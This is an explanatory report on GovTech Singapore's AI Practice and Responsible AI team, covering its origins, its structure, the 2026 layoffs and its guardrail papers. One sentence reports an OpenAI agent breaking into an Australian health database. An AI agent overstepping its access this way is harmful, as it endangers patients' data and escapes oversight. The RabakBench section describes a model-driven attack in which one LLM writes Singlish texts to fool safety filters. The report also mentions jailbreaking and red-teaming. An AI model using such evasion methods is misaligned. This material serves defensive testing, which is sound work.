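# GovTech Singapore's AI Practice and Responsible AI team: origins, structure and published work

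## From a data science group to the AI Practice: what official records show

The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) builds and runs digital systems for Singapore's public sector. It is a statutory board, a public body with its own Act of Parliament and board of directors, under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). One of its best-known products is Singpass, the digital identity residents use to log in to government services.

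The AI Practice is the GovTech unit that builds skills and sets standards in artificial intelligence. It includes the Responsible AI team, which works on the safety, robustness and fairness of government AI systems. Khoo (2026), the team's technical lead, says on his website that the team is part of the AI Practice.

Much of the team's work concerns LLM applications. An LLM application, such as an agency's chatbot, combines a large language model (a system that has learned to write text from very large amounts of it) with instructions, document search and filters. Safety testing means sending an application prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and counting how often it gives them. A guardrail is a filter that blocks or flags unsafe content going into or coming out of an application. GovTech says in its *Annual Report 2024/2025* that it pioneered both safety testing and guardrails for chatbots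 across the government.

The unit behind this work is older than chatbots of this kind. Its history goes back to GovTech's first months and to a decision that the state should again employ people who could build software.

### Why the government went back to building its own systems

Singapore set up a National Computer Board in 1981, after a study led by Tony Tan, then Minister of Education, called for a dedicated body to computerise the country. GovTech's *The History of AI* (2025) traces the agency's origins to the board. For much of the time in between, however, the government bought its technology from outside firms.

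Chang Sau Sheong, GovTech's chief technology officer, told Rutkowska in an interview for Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, that the government outsourced heavily to vendors from the 1990s to the early 2010s. He said that as a result it lost the in-house ability to write code, understand technology and use it to drive strategy. Around 2014–15 it began to bring that expertise back.

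The loss also left agencies with ageing systems. Chang described systems that are 10, 15 or 20 years old, some first built on mainframes decades ago. Many depend so heavily on one vendor that updating them is difficult and expensive, and an agency without its own engineers has little choice but to pay that vendor to do it. Hundreds of agencies each run dozens of systems, so the ageing ones number in the thousands.

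Chang came from the private sector about two years before the interview, so his account of the 1990s is the agency's version of its past rather than first-hand testimony. It agrees with what ministers said when GovTech opened. GovInsider's *GovTech must 'offer value' to win partner agencies* reports that Janil Puthucheary, then a minister of state, said GovTech's purpose was to build a core of engineering excellence in government.

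In its launch release, GovTech dated its creation to October 2016, when the government restructured the Infocomm Development Authority, which had overseen both government technology and the wider infocomm industry. GovTech's legal basis is section 3 of the *Government Technology Agency Act 2016*, available on Singapore Statutes Online. The government merged the rest of the Authority with the media regulator the same year.

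When GovTech launched, its chief executive, Jacqueline Poh, told GovInsider that it already ran the technology functions inside at least 60 of the government's 99 agencies and served all of them in some way. It therefore had staff posted across most of the public sector from the first day. It still had to build its engineering core, and data science was one of the areas where it started.

### The Data Science Division

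In GovTech's first year, its central data unit was called the "Data Science Group" and was part of a larger unit called Government Digital Services. Basu (2016) interviewed one of the group's members in *Elaine Liew, Data Scientist, GovTech, Singapore*. Liew said the group aimed to help agencies base policy on evidence, partly through analysis and partly through tools that agencies could use themselves. One of her projects used electricity consumption and public transport data to infer production and employment in industrial estates, so that officials could see economic changes sooner. Another mapped relationships between people or firms to find possible fraud.

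By March 2017 the unit was the Data Science Division, still within Government Digital Services, and Liu Feng-Yuan was its director. The move from group to division may have been only a change of name, since the parent unit and the kind of work stayed the same. *Liu Feng-Yuan*, a profile from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), lists healthcare, transport, fraud detection and operations management among the division's fields.

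GovTech's *Serving citizens better with Big Data* describes a typical case from that period. The division used ordinary text classification to sort hundreds of thousands of feedback emails to the Housing and Development Board, the public housing agency, by topic. About a third were about collecting keys. The board had been assigning collection dates, and after the analysis it let new homeowners choose their own. The result mattered because the board, which alone could make that change, acted on it.

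### DSAID and the hub-and-spoke model

By September 2018, the group's name included artificial intelligence. *Conversations with Li Hongyi*, by Er and Mock, introduced Li as a deputy director of the Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Division (DSAID). GovTech's page on the division, *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, lists five areas of expertise: quantitative strategy, capability development, AI platforms, video analytics and data engineering. Some of these involve making products for other agencies, while others involve helping those agencies become more capable.

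*Bringing Data into the Heart of Digital Government* (2019), an article in the Singapore Civil Service College's journal *Ethos*, gives the clearest account of how DSAID worked with the rest of the government. It describes a hub-and-spoke model.

1. GovTech gathers scarce engineers and data scientists in one central team, the hub, because few agencies could hire enough of them alone.
2. The central team takes on "use cases", meaning data projects that start from an agency's real problem, and finishes them quickly to show sceptical officials that the approach is worth having.
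3. The team then meets its limit. It knows data but does not know housing, transport or tax as the agencies do, and agencies must in the end run their own data work.
4. GovTech therefore places teams inside the agencies. These forward-deployed teams are the spokes.
5. Meanwhile the centre builds shared systems and infrastructure, so that the agencies need not each build their own.

The obstacle to the model was mostly administrative. Combining data from several agencies took many months because each exchange had to be negotiated separately and officials had to extract and clean the records by hand. A new data strategy in June 2018 set a target of seven working days for core government data. The estimates of the delay came from DSAID's project work and, according to *Ethos*, were instrumental in shaping the strategy.

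A 2016 investigation illustrates the model's first three steps, although it predates the model's published description. From August of that year, trains on Singapore's Circle Line lost their signal at irregular intervals and stopped for safety. After a bad peak-hour breakdown in November, Liu received a request for help early on a Saturday and found several volunteers. GovTech's *The Passion of Data-driven Policy* describes how they investigated.

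The team had the time, place, train and direction of travel for each breakdown. Several plots of this data showed no pattern. The team then tried a Marey chart, which plots time against distance along the line, so that a moving train appears as a diagonal. On this chart, the faults followed one another in a single direction at about the speed of a train. This suggested that a train on the opposite track was disabling others as it passed them. The team checked which trains had been in service when the faults occurred and identified one, PV46. Transport authorities ran it on the line the next day, and the faults came back. After they withdrew it, the breakdowns stopped.

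A small central team, with no railway background that the article mentions, took a weekend to find the answer to a problem that had puzzled others for months. It needed the operators' track, trains and staff to confirm the finding, and the later steps of the model are meant to deal with this dependence. The article is GovTech's own write-up of a talk by Liu, and agencies do not usually give talks about cases they failed to solve, so it is good evidence of how the division worked but no evidence of how often it succeeded.

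A second unit, Li's Open Government Products team, came out of DSAID and was part of the division in 2018. It built the parking app Parking.sg and other public services. That June, a few of its engineers joined officials from the Government Data Office to build Vault.Gov.SG, a catalogue where public officers could look up government datasets and download samples. They had a basic version ready for testing within three months.

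Open Government Products became a separate division of GovTech in July 2019, according to GovInsider's *An engineer as civil servant*. *Ethos* still lists it as a DSAID team in an issue from the same month, presumably because the text was written before the move. Open Government Products has since grown to nearly 200 officers, about double its size in 2024. DSAID kept its platforms and video analytics and continued to make products, but without its most visible product builders.

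### Products on one side, practices on the other

Chang later made a similar division in a much larger part of GovTech. He told Rutkowska that one of his main changes was to separate building products from building capability, and that he set up an organisation for each.

Government Digital Products builds and runs the central products that many agencies share and the infrastructure on which agencies build their own. The Government Technology Office (GTO) is more like the office of a company's chief technology officer. It brings together GovTech's "practices", each responsible for one technical discipline. Chang's examples were software engineering, product management, user experience design, AI and data engineering. A practice's job is to keep people in its discipline skilled, wherever in the government they work, so that the public sector does not fall behind industry.

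Chang gave an example of how the two sides fit together. GovTech runs hackathons where public officers propose ideas and its engineers help to build a first version, which the agency then takes back to develop, staff or put out to a vendor. Perhaps 12 of 15 teams would propose the same tool, one to summarise documents. Teaching officers what AI can do is capability work, but once a dozen teams want the same tool, it makes more sense to build it once, as GovTech did with AIBots, a platform where agencies upload documents and ask questions about them.

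A practice that sets standards but runs few products has to persuade product teams to follow them, a difficulty the interview does not cover. This is harder for safety work, because the people who test an application are not the people who must launch it on time. That separation can make the testers more independent but also easier to ignore, and an organisation chart does not show which has happened.

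### When DSAID became the AI Practice

Official records give only a range of dates for this change. A copy of the Singapore Government Directory archived on 18 April 2024 still lists Jason See as senior director of DSAID, with three directors for data science and AI below him. It also lists him as senior director "designate" of the Education Cluster, so his departure was already planned. The page covers Chang's office but doesn't mention the names Government Digital Products or Government Technology Office, which suggests that the wider reorganisation was also still to come.

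The arrangement had changed by August 2025, when the leadership pages of the 2024/2025 annual report showed See in the education post, Chang in charge of both new organisations, and Tan Pei En as assistant chief executive for data and AI in the GTO. The AI Practice itself appears in a GovTech recruitment notice, *Assistant Director, Capability Management & Partnerships, AI Practice*, in a copy dated September 2025. On this evidence, the change came after April 2024 and no later than September 2025.

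Such records can lag behind events. GovTech's web page for DSAID still described the division in the present tense in November 2025, two months after the notice that names the AI Practice. The April 2024 entry could be out of date in the same way, so the window may begin somewhat earlier. A directory is reliable for showing that a post exists and what name is attached to it, but much less reliable for dating changes to either.

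The claim that the AI Practice "succeeded" DSAID is also an inference, though a fair one, since DSAID's head moved on and a senior post for data and AI appeared in the GTO at about the same time. But the annual report suggests that DSAID's work was split up more than simply renamed. Capability development had been one of DSAID's five areas, and by 2025 a GTO team was running the AI bootcamps and prompt-writing competitions for public officers. AI products, however, were developed in Government Digital Products, where an "AI Programme" built a hub for detecting deepfakes. If that reading is right, the AI Practice inherited DSAID's role as a centre of expertise but only part of its role in building products.

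In April 2026, GovTech advertised for a head of the practice. The advertisement, *Head, AI Practice*, gave the post responsibility for governance, standards and best practices in AI. By May 2026, GovTech was also recruiting for a separate AI Strategy Office. GovTech's *Our team* (2026), updated on 19 October, still lists Chang as head of both Government Digital Products and the GTO, but no longer lists Tan Pei En.

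### The workforce change of 2026

In July 2026 GovTech announced the largest change to its staff since its formation. The reasons its chairman, Chng Kai Fong, gave in a letter to employees (GovTech, 2026) closely resemble those for creating the agency ten years earlier. Chng wrote that GovTech must stop managing projects that vendors deliver and start owning and running products itself. Vendors work well when the buyer can specify the goal in advance, Chng argued, but critical systems need constant adjustment, which requires in-house skills. The agency still had to make this argument in 2026, which suggests that the shift of 2014–15 was incomplete.

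The first phase covered 305 officers. MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 4 August that 102 of them would stay in their roles or move to others where the agency still needed their skills, 110 would retrain through apprenticeships on full pay, and GovTech would retrench (make redundant) the remaining 93. GovTech first decided which roles it would need and then judged each officer's fit with them. Several members of Parliament asked why an agency that was hiring could not place more of its own people. The ministry answered that there are limits to how quickly and at what scale staff can be retrained. One member had also asked how many of the 93 officers GovTech had assessed, interviewed and offered vacant posts, but the ministry's reply did not include those figures.

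A second phase followed on 22 October. Another 106 officers are staying in their roles, 106 may retrain and 38 are leaving, bringing the total retrenched to 131, according to AsiaOne's *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second phase of layoffs* (2026). The agency expects the last phase in mid-2027.

The overall scale is less clear. Koh (2026), in *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second wave of layoffs*, puts the workforce at 3,900 and the total share "affected" at 7 to 9 per cent, or about 270 to 350 people. But 555 officers went through review in the first two phases alone, so the percentage must count something narrower. AsiaOne takes it to be the reduction in staff. If so, the final phase could be larger than the first two together. Chng expects GovTech to employ more people at the end of the process than at the start, as it hires software engineers, product managers, designers, data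 specialists and cybersecurity staff.

None of the official statements mentions the AI Practice. The first phase covered six forward-deployed teams from Government Digital Transformation, the part of GovTech that works inside other agencies, and later phases are to cover the rest of those teams. The practice belongs to the GTO, and the posts at risk are mainly in project delivery and vendor management. It is still uncertain whether the first phase included the practice, because it also covered one central function, which Chng did not specify, according to Tabla's *GovTech retrenches 93 staff* (2026), a reprint of a Straits Times report.

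## What the Responsible AI team is for, and where it sits in government

GovTech's staffing announcements do not cover individual teams. Most public information about the Responsible AI team comes from recruitment notices and guidance that the team maintains. Recruitment notices are reliable on a few points, such as the duties of a job and the unit it belongs to, because applicants need to know them. They also advertise work that the agency hopes to do. The team's notices give no headcount, budget or results, and they are a poor guide to its authority, because a team can offer help that no one is required to accept.

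### When the team began

GovTech does not appear to have published a founding date for the team. The earliest trace of it is a GovTech job ad, *AI Engineer, Responsible AI*, posted around 13 September 2024. In the ad, GovTech placed the team in its "Artificial Intelligence Tech Practice", so the change from DSAID to the AI Practice had happened by then, probably after the April 2024 directory entry. The other records would allow a date up to a year later.

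The team's work seems to be older than its name. By mid-2024, GovTech had contributed a tool for spotting vulgar terms in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, to Project Moonshot, a national toolkit for testing generative AI. In Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*, an official credited the tool to GovTech without naming a team. The team's blog still has DSAID's initials in its web address. These details are consistent with a group that already worked in DSAID and took its present name in the reorganisation, but they don't prove it.

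### Two descriptions of the job

In the engineer notice, GovTech wrote that the team wants to ensure AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and ethical", and gave it three tasks:

1. testing the safety of language-model systems, and assessing the fairness of "high-impact" AI systems;
2. developing guardrails for the government's language-model systems;
3. improving understanding of responsible AI across the public sector.

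GovTech's *Data Scientist, Responsible AI (AI Practice)* describes the team differently, as one that develops technical capabilities in "defining, measuring, and mitigating" problems, partly through applied research. The team also tests agentic AI, which means systems that plan and carry out the steps of a task themselves, such as querying a database or sending an email. Its data scientists fine-tune models (train existing models further), partly for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

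GovTech used both descriptions in 2025, so it did not simply switch from one to the other. The phrase "safe, trustworthy, and ethical" also appears in the overview of GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook*, a guide for government developers, as updated in April 2025. GovTech was using the "measuring" description in April 2026 and again in May, when it offered S$7,000 to S$10,000 a month for a data scientist with two to five years' experience. The descriptions also differ partly because the jobs do. The engineers mainly run tests and build guardrails, while the data scientists also design the tests.

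The change of verb still matters because testing cannot ensure that a chatbot is safe. Testers can try only a small share of what users might type. But they can define a kind of failure, count it and reduce it, which is the work the data scientist notice describes.

The notices also name different groups that the team works with. Engineers were to work closely with the teams building AI products and help them adopt testing and guardrails. The data scientist notice describes the team as giving technical guidance to policymakers and doesn't mention product teams.

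Both descriptions centre on LLM applications. In the engineer notice, only the fairness assessments cover more than language models, and GovTech did not say which systems count as high-impact. In the data scientist notice, the goal covers government AI systems in general, but the testing is for LLMs and agentic AI, which is normally built around an LLM. Fairness assessment now appears only as experience that GovTech would like applicants to have. The team's public test results also centre on LLMs. GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* includes a test of whether models refuse harmful requests when they act as a career adviser, a physics tutor or a writer of job descriptions.

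### The six principles

GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025), an article published that November, sets out six principles for the agency's AI work:

- safety: developing and using AI should not cause negative consequences;
- fairness: outputs should be free of bias and discrimination;
- robustness: systems should perform reliably and as intended;
- security and privacy: systems should protect citizens' sensitive data;
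- explainability: the people whom a decision affects should be able to understand it;
- transparency: it should be possible to trace how a system behaves and how its makers designed it.

The team's own work covers these GovTech principles unevenly. The data scientist notice lists safety, robustness and fairness as the qualities the team is trying to improve. In the article, GovTech matches the playbook to safety and fairness, AI Guardian to robustness and security, and LionGuard 2, a filter for unsafe text in Singapore's languages, to fairness and safety. It matches no tool to explainability or transparency.

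For those two, GovTech gives a general assurance that citizens can understand how AI-assisted decisions about them are made, but no example of a service where they can. This gap matters for LLM applications because a language model can always produce a reason for its answer, but that reason may have little to do with how it reached the answer. GovTech also says that officers oversee every AI-assisted decision affecting citizens, but this is a commitment about how agencies work, which testing the software cannot confirm.

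The team's lead was more cautious than the article that quotes her. She said that if AI systems follow the principles, "then we are guaranteed, or rather, we are more assured" of using AI responsibly.

### Who leads it

The article gives her name only as Jessica. She is probably Jessica Foo, who wrote *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, with Shaun Khoo and a university co-author named Lee.

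As technical lead, Khoo heads a group of applied scientists and interns. The two roles are compatible if Jessica runs the team and Khoo directs its technical work. But his page dates from April 2026, five months after the article, so the leadership could have changed in between. Since January 2026 he has also been Assistant Head of the whole AI Practice, responsible for strategy, engagement and partnerships. He says that in that role he has changed how the practice decides which difficult public-sector problems to take on.

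It is less clear who holds the top post. GovTech took applications for Head of the AI Practice until 19 April 2026. Khoo's page, last updated that day, still listed him as Assistant Head. GovTech does not seem to have announced an appointment since. Its leadership page of October 2026 lists nobody below the executive committee, which is above the level of a practice head, so it cannot show whether the post is filled. No assistant chief executive on that page now has data and AI in their title, so the head may report directly to Chang at the Government Technology Office.

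The practice has a broader scope than the team. GovTech's *AI Practice*, its page on the office's documentation portal, includes developing models and running them in service, alongside ethics, governance and fairness. Those headings contain little so far because the practice is still moving its documents to the portal.

### Who writes the rules

The team's main written guidance is the playbook. GovTech wrote it for application developers in government who are keen to launch AI products but worried about the risks. It explains concepts such as fairness and interpretability, recommends practical steps and points to further reading. Developers are meant to identify the risks at each stage of a project, test the application's output, add guardrails and talk to the AI Practice. GovTech hopes they will then "ship fast and responsibly".

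The playbook covers only the technical side. For governance, GovTech refers developers to circulars from MDDI on how the government may use, develop and deploy LLM systems. For security, it refers them to guidelines from the Cyber Security Agency, the national authority in that field.

The government's central rules on language models predate any trace of the team. In a July 2023 letter to a newspaper, *Public service will manage risks of using AI* (Weng, 2023), the director of the National AI Office, then part of the Prime Minister's Office, wrote that the government had set rules for cyber and data security and that every officer remained responsible for their own work. The director disclosed at the end that Pair, the government's internal AI assistant, had helped improve the letter. MDDI now speaks for these rules and has told Parliament that it requires technical and contractual safeguards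 for government data in AI systems, with stricter safeguards for more sensitive data.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which came out of the same 2016 restructuring as GovTech, writes frameworks and tests for the whole country, including companies. It produced the Model AI Governance Framework with the data protection commission, and GovTech describes its own job as turning that framework into engineering processes and tools for agencies. At least some of IMDA's guidance is optional, since MDDI calls IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots a "voluntary baseline".

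IMDA has also been moving into testing. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA released a starter kit for checking LLM applications in January 2026 and another for AI agents on 14 October. That day, it also named the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. Private firms can go to one of these companies to have a chatbot tested, while government agencies can go to GovTech.

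The Singapore AI Safety Institute, which advised on the agent kit, does research and evaluates AI models for safety risks, while the Responsible AI team mostly tests applications. Application tests matter because a model that behaves well in general can still give bad answers once an agency has added its own instructions and documents. The team's 2025 paper *Measuring What Matters* argues for testing applications because doing so helps their developers take responsibility for safety. It acknowledges that such testing may shift the burden away from the companies that build the models, so it presents application tests as an addition to those companies' own evaluations.

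In practice, the people who write rules and the people who test systems overlap. Before his current post, Khoo held a dual appointment that included MDDI's National AI Group, where he worked on AI governance for the public sector. AI Verify Foundation's *Beyond the Hype*, an account of a public event on testing, credits the talk on AI Guardian to Benjamin Goh of the "National Group & GovTech Singapore", presumably meaning the National AI Group. These connections give the team a way to influence rules it has no power to issue.

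The rules for agents are now open to such influence. In October 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health database, members of Parliament asked how well Singapore's systems would withstand a similar attack. Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that the government said existing guidelines apply to agents, it is reviewing how to strengthen them, and agencies are running trials. No agency had received a report of an unsupervised agent attacking its systems. The framework by Khoo, Foo and Lee addresses many of the same issues, since it links an agent's capabilities to specific risks and to technical controls for each. Adoption is voluntary, and Tan does not report any plan to build the framework into the revised rules.

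### Whether the team can stop a launch

The public evidence suggests that the team's role is advisory. In the engineer job notice, GovTech said the team works with product teams to make safety standards easy for them to meet. The 2025 article describes tools that agencies "can apply". GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (April 2026) describes how GovTech supports other agencies with testing and guardrails, and how the test results help those agencies choose their own safeguards. In its job notices, GovTech asks for programmers who have tried to break language models, for instance by jailbreaking them (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), but not for experience in audit or enforcement, which a team with the power to refuse approval would probably want.

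Some testing seems to be compulsory. In May 2026, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that AI tools for public officers go through safety and accuracy testing before deployment, but it did not say who does the testing or who decides whether a tool has passed. Its reply to another question on 4 August suggests that agencies decide. In that reply, MDDI (2026) said that agencies assess the benefits, costs and risks of their own AI deployments, within government-wide requirements for procurement, governance and security, and must put in place appropriate safeguards and human oversight.

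According to the two replies, agencies must test, but neither reply indicates that they must use this team or accept its findings. Little of this is visible from outside. The member had asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI, but the ministry gave no number in its August reply, saying that a simple count of systems would not be a meaningful measure of progress.

Within the AI Practice, the head comes closest to having formal power. GovTech advertised the post with duties that included ensuring compliance with regulations and defining how staff validate models and assess their risks. Those duties apply "across the organization", which probably means GovTech and not the ministries it serves. Any right to block another agency's launch would more likely be set out in MDDI's circulars, which the ministry does not appear to have made public.

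GovTech also gets safeguards into use by making them the default. Its PlatformAI service gives agencies access to commercial language models that it has already approved, and according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, those models come with GovTech's guardrails built in. Agencies that build on the platform get the filters without asking the team for them, but would have to add their own if they built elsewhere.

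## The named staff and what they have published

The team's research papers name people who did some of the work described in GovTech's job notices, and explain how they did it. The papers also add to the signs that the team grew out of GovTech's DSAID division. In July 2024, two months before the team's first known job ad, *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) described a filter for unsafe Singlish text. Khoo's online CV, *Work Experience*, lists a responsible AI project from his time as a data scientist at DSAID.

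### What author lists can show

The author lists are good evidence of who worked on the papers but weaker evidence of which team those people belonged to, because most of the papers give the affiliation only as GovTech. GovTech credited the Responsible AI team with LionGuard, MinorBench, KnowOrNot and RabakBench in its data scientist notice, and Khoo adds the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework on his website.

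Some authors were not permanent staff. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) presents a filter for off-topic requests. Chan, of the National University of Singapore (NUS), worked on the filter as a GovTech intern. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes a publicly released tool for testing chatbots. Prasad, also of NUS, shares first authorship of that paper.

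GovTech also publishes models and data on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The page belongs to the whole AI Practice and includes a tool for recognising plants and animals as well as the team's filters, so people named there do not necessarily work on responsible AI.

The team also did work for one agency without writing it up as research. In *about me*, an earlier biography, Khoo mentions a fairness assessment of an internal tool that drafts testimonials.

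### The recurring authors

Jessica Foo and Shaun Khoo wrote the first LionGuard paper, and they wrote the framework for AI agents with an academic co-author. Khoo was also first author on *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), which tested how language models answer children.

Gabriel Chua led the work on the off-topic filter. He and Leanne Tan share first authorship of two papers on Singapore's languages. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan et al., 2025) introduced the RabakBench test set, and *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) presented the new version of the LionGuard filter. Both papers use harm categories from work led by Goh Jia Yi, the first author of *Measuring What Matters*.

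The main academic collaborator is Roy Ka-Wei Lee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). He co-wrote RabakBench and LionGuard 2, which list him under both GovTech and SUTD, and the agent framework, which lists him only under SUTD. He may therefore have held a post at GovTech for a time.

These few people probably make up much of the team. In his CV, written when he was technical co-lead, Khoo said he oversaw three data scientists, whose work included LionGuard 2, the playbook and the Responsible AI (RAI) Benchmark.

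| Work | Date | Named authors | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | July 2024 | Foo, Khoo | Filters unsafe Singlish text |
| Off-topic guardrail | November 2024 | Chua, Chan, Khoo | Detects requests outside a chatbot's purpose |
| MinorBench | March 2025 | Khoo, Chua, Shong | Tests whether models refuse unsuitable questions from children |
| KnowOrNot | May 2025 | Foo, Prasad, Khoo | Tests whether a chatbot declines when its documents lack the answer |
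| Measuring What Matters | 2025 | Goh, Khoo, Iskandar, Chua, Tan, Foo | Sets out a way to test LLM applications for safety |
| RabakBench | July 2025 | Chua, Tan, Ge, Lee | Tests filters in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil |
| LionGuard 2 | July 2025 | Tan, Chua, Ge, Lee | Extends LionGuard to more languages |
| LionGuard 2.1 | By November 2025 | None | Updates LionGuard 2 |
| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | December 2025 | Khoo, Foo, Lee | Links what an agent can do to risks and controls |
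| RAI Benchmark | By 2025, updated 2026 | None | Publishes safety, robustness and fairness scores for models |
| RubricBench | 2026 | None | Dataset of 108 entries, with no stated purpose |

### Who has joined or left

In the second half of 2025, GovTech's member list on Hugging Face included all five recurring GovTech authors, two of them under shortened names. A 2026 copy of the list still included Khoo, Tan and Goh, but not Chua or Foo.

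The evidence that Chua has left is slightly stronger. His own profile, gabrielchua, once listed the AI Practice among his organisations, but a later copy does not. The site probably draws both pages from the same membership record, though, so they may be only one piece of evidence. Neither he nor GovTech seems to have announced that he has left.

Foo's case matters more because she was probably the team's lead in November 2025. She is missing from the list, perhaps because she has left or only because she no longer uses the shared account. The list may also be incomplete. An account called rohanjaggi updated the RAI Benchmark in 2026 but does not obviously match any of the ten names shown. The new names include Anshu Singh, Choong Kai Zhe and Lê Xuân Hiếu, who could be working on any of the practice's projects.

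Papers from 2026 are hard to find. All the research Khoo named on his website in April 2026 dates from 2025 or earlier. RubricBench, published from Tan's account, shows that staff are still releasing data, but GovTech lists it without naming the authors or the team.

### How LionGuard works

LionGuard is the best example of the team's method because the later filters and tests reuse much of it. It addresses the difficulty of filtering Singlish, which mixes English with Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese, and has some insults that look harmless to an outsider. For example, one slur for Indian nationals is the abbreviation of a trade agreement, and a filter trained on American websites is unlikely to flag it.

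Foo and Khoo started with about 8.9 million comments posted from 2020 to 2023 in Reddit groups about Singapore and a HardwareZone forum known for abusive posts. Few of the comments were unsafe, partly because moderators remove the worst ones. Foo and Khoo therefore picked out whole threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words, and sampled 69,000 texts from them. They added another 69,000 from the remaining comments, for a total of 138,000.

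They then defined seven categories of risk: hateful, harassing, sexual, toxic and violent content, and content that encourages self-harm or public harm. The categories combine those of existing filters with Singapore's codes for online content.

The team used language models to label the texts. The prompt explained Singlish slang, gave labelled examples and told the model to consider each category in turn before answering. To choose the models, the team labelled 200 deliberately difficult texts by hand, 143 of them as unsafe. Meta's Llama 2 labelled nearly all of them unsafe, so Foo and Khoo dropped it and kept GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2. For the safe-or-unsafe label, they used only the 99,597 texts on which all three models agreed.

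They also paid 95 people who understood Singlish to label 11,997 of the texts, with three people labelling each text. All three agreed on whether a text was safe only 53% of the time. When the people all agreed and the models did too, the people and the models gave the same answer 94% of the time. This is good evidence for the models' labels on clear cases, but it covers only 3,332 texts and leaves out the disputed ones, where a filter is most likely to make mistakes.

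The filter uses an existing embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A ridge classifier, a basic statistical model, then turns the numbers into a risk score. More complex classifiers did no better.

#### What the 14% and 51% mean

Foo and Khoo reported gains of 14% over general moderation tools in deciding whether a text is unsafe, and of up to 51% on individual categories. Both figures are differences in PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. Making a filter stricter usually raises recall and lowers precision. PR-AUC summarises this trade-off across all levels of strictness, and a perfect filter scores 1.

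LionGuard scored 0.819 on the basic decision, 14 percentage points more than the best of its three rivals, OpenAI's Moderation API, which scored 0.675. The figure of 51 matches the gap on violent content between LionGuard, which scored 0.514, and its weakest rival, Meta's LlamaGuard, which scored 0.005. OpenAI's tool scored 0.137 on violent content, 38 points below LionGuard, and came within two points of LionGuard on self-harm.

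At the usual cut-off, LionGuard caught 81% of unsafe texts, compared with 56% for OpenAI's tool. However, 37% of the texts LionGuard flagged were safe, compared with 26% of those flagged by OpenAI's tool. An agency that switched from OpenAI's tool to LionGuard would catch more abuse but also block more harmless messages.

The results for single categories are based on very few examples. The dataset had 7,295 toxic texts but only 153 violent ones and 82 about self-harm. Foo and Khoo kept 15% of the data for the final test, which would leave about 23 violent texts and 12 about self-harm. Classifying just a few of these differently could change the scores a great deal.

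The three language models also labelled both the training and test data in every category, so LionGuard's score measures how well it agrees with the models whose labels it was trained on. The systems it was compared with were trained on other definitions of unsafe text, and this difference probably explains some of the 14-point gain.

### RabakBench

RabakBench is a set of texts for comparing filters. Chua and colleagues again began with local forum comments and reworded some as requests to a chatbot. They added 293 texts from an automated attack, in which one language model wrote Singlish texts to fool existing filters and another analysed their failures. A person removed texts that made no sense or did not fit local usage.

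Three newer language models labelled the results by majority vote. The team chose them from six candidates by comparing their answers with those of six people on 50 texts. Translation models often tone down abuse, so language professionals prepared 20 examples each in Chinese, Malay and Tamil to show how harsh the translations should be. GPT-4o mini then translated the set into those languages. The finished set has 1,341 texts in each of four languages, or 5,364 in all.

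Chua and colleagues tested 13 filters, not including LionGuard. They scored each out of 100 using F1, which combines precision and recall. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best average, 82, and Amazon's filter had the worst, 22. Amazon's scored 67 on Singlish but less than 1 on Chinese and Tamil. Most filters also wrongly flagged a Singlish phrase about jumping onto train tracks as a serious risk of self-harm, although local people commonly use it to express frustration.

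*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers seven Southeast Asian languages, criticises RabakBench for mostly reflecting how people talk to one another, because its texts come from forums. Using a model to reword the texts only partly answers this criticism, since a forum insult turned into a question may still differ from what people type into a government chatbot.

### What LionGuard 2 changed

Tan and colleagues replaced the seven categories with six, most of which have two levels of severity. They also replaced the embedding model with a multilingual one from OpenAI. The new filter covers English, Chinese and Malay, and covers Tamil less well.

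It needed far less data, with a training set of 26,207 texts. These were mostly forum comments, with some reworded as chatbot requests and some from public English datasets. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone and 81.5 for the two together. Only the data changed between these tests, not the architecture, so the results are the strongest support in any of the team's papers for building a local filter.

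The team retrains the classifier in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. But the classifier depends on OpenAI's embedding model, so GovTech may have to retrain and retest it if OpenAI changes that model.

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with six other companies' filters and its own predecessor on 17 datasets. One was an internal test set, twelve came from three Singapore benchmarks in four languages each, and four were general English sets. LionGuard 2 came first on 12, including every Singlish, Chinese and Malay set, but trailed at least one rival on every Tamil set and on two of the general English sets. The two general English sets it won contain only unsafe prompts, so they don't measure how often it blocks harmless ones.

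RabakBench favours LionGuard 2 because the two share their harm categories, their type of source text and the three models that labelled them. SGHateCheck is a better test because it dates from 2024, before this pipeline, although Lee also co-wrote it. On SGHateCheck, LionGuard 2 scored 98.8 for Singlish and the best rival scored 89.6.

Tan and colleagues also give the Chinese and Malay results on RabakBench in conflicting order. The Chinese score is almost certainly 88 and the Malay score 78. GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* gives the scores this way, and the results for the rival LlamaGuard 4 match those in the RabakBench paper only in this order. GovInsider also reports Chua as saying that LionGuard 2 matched or outperformed 16 moderation systems. Tan and colleagues' paper includes fewer than half that many, and 16 may be a mix-up with the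 number of public datasets.

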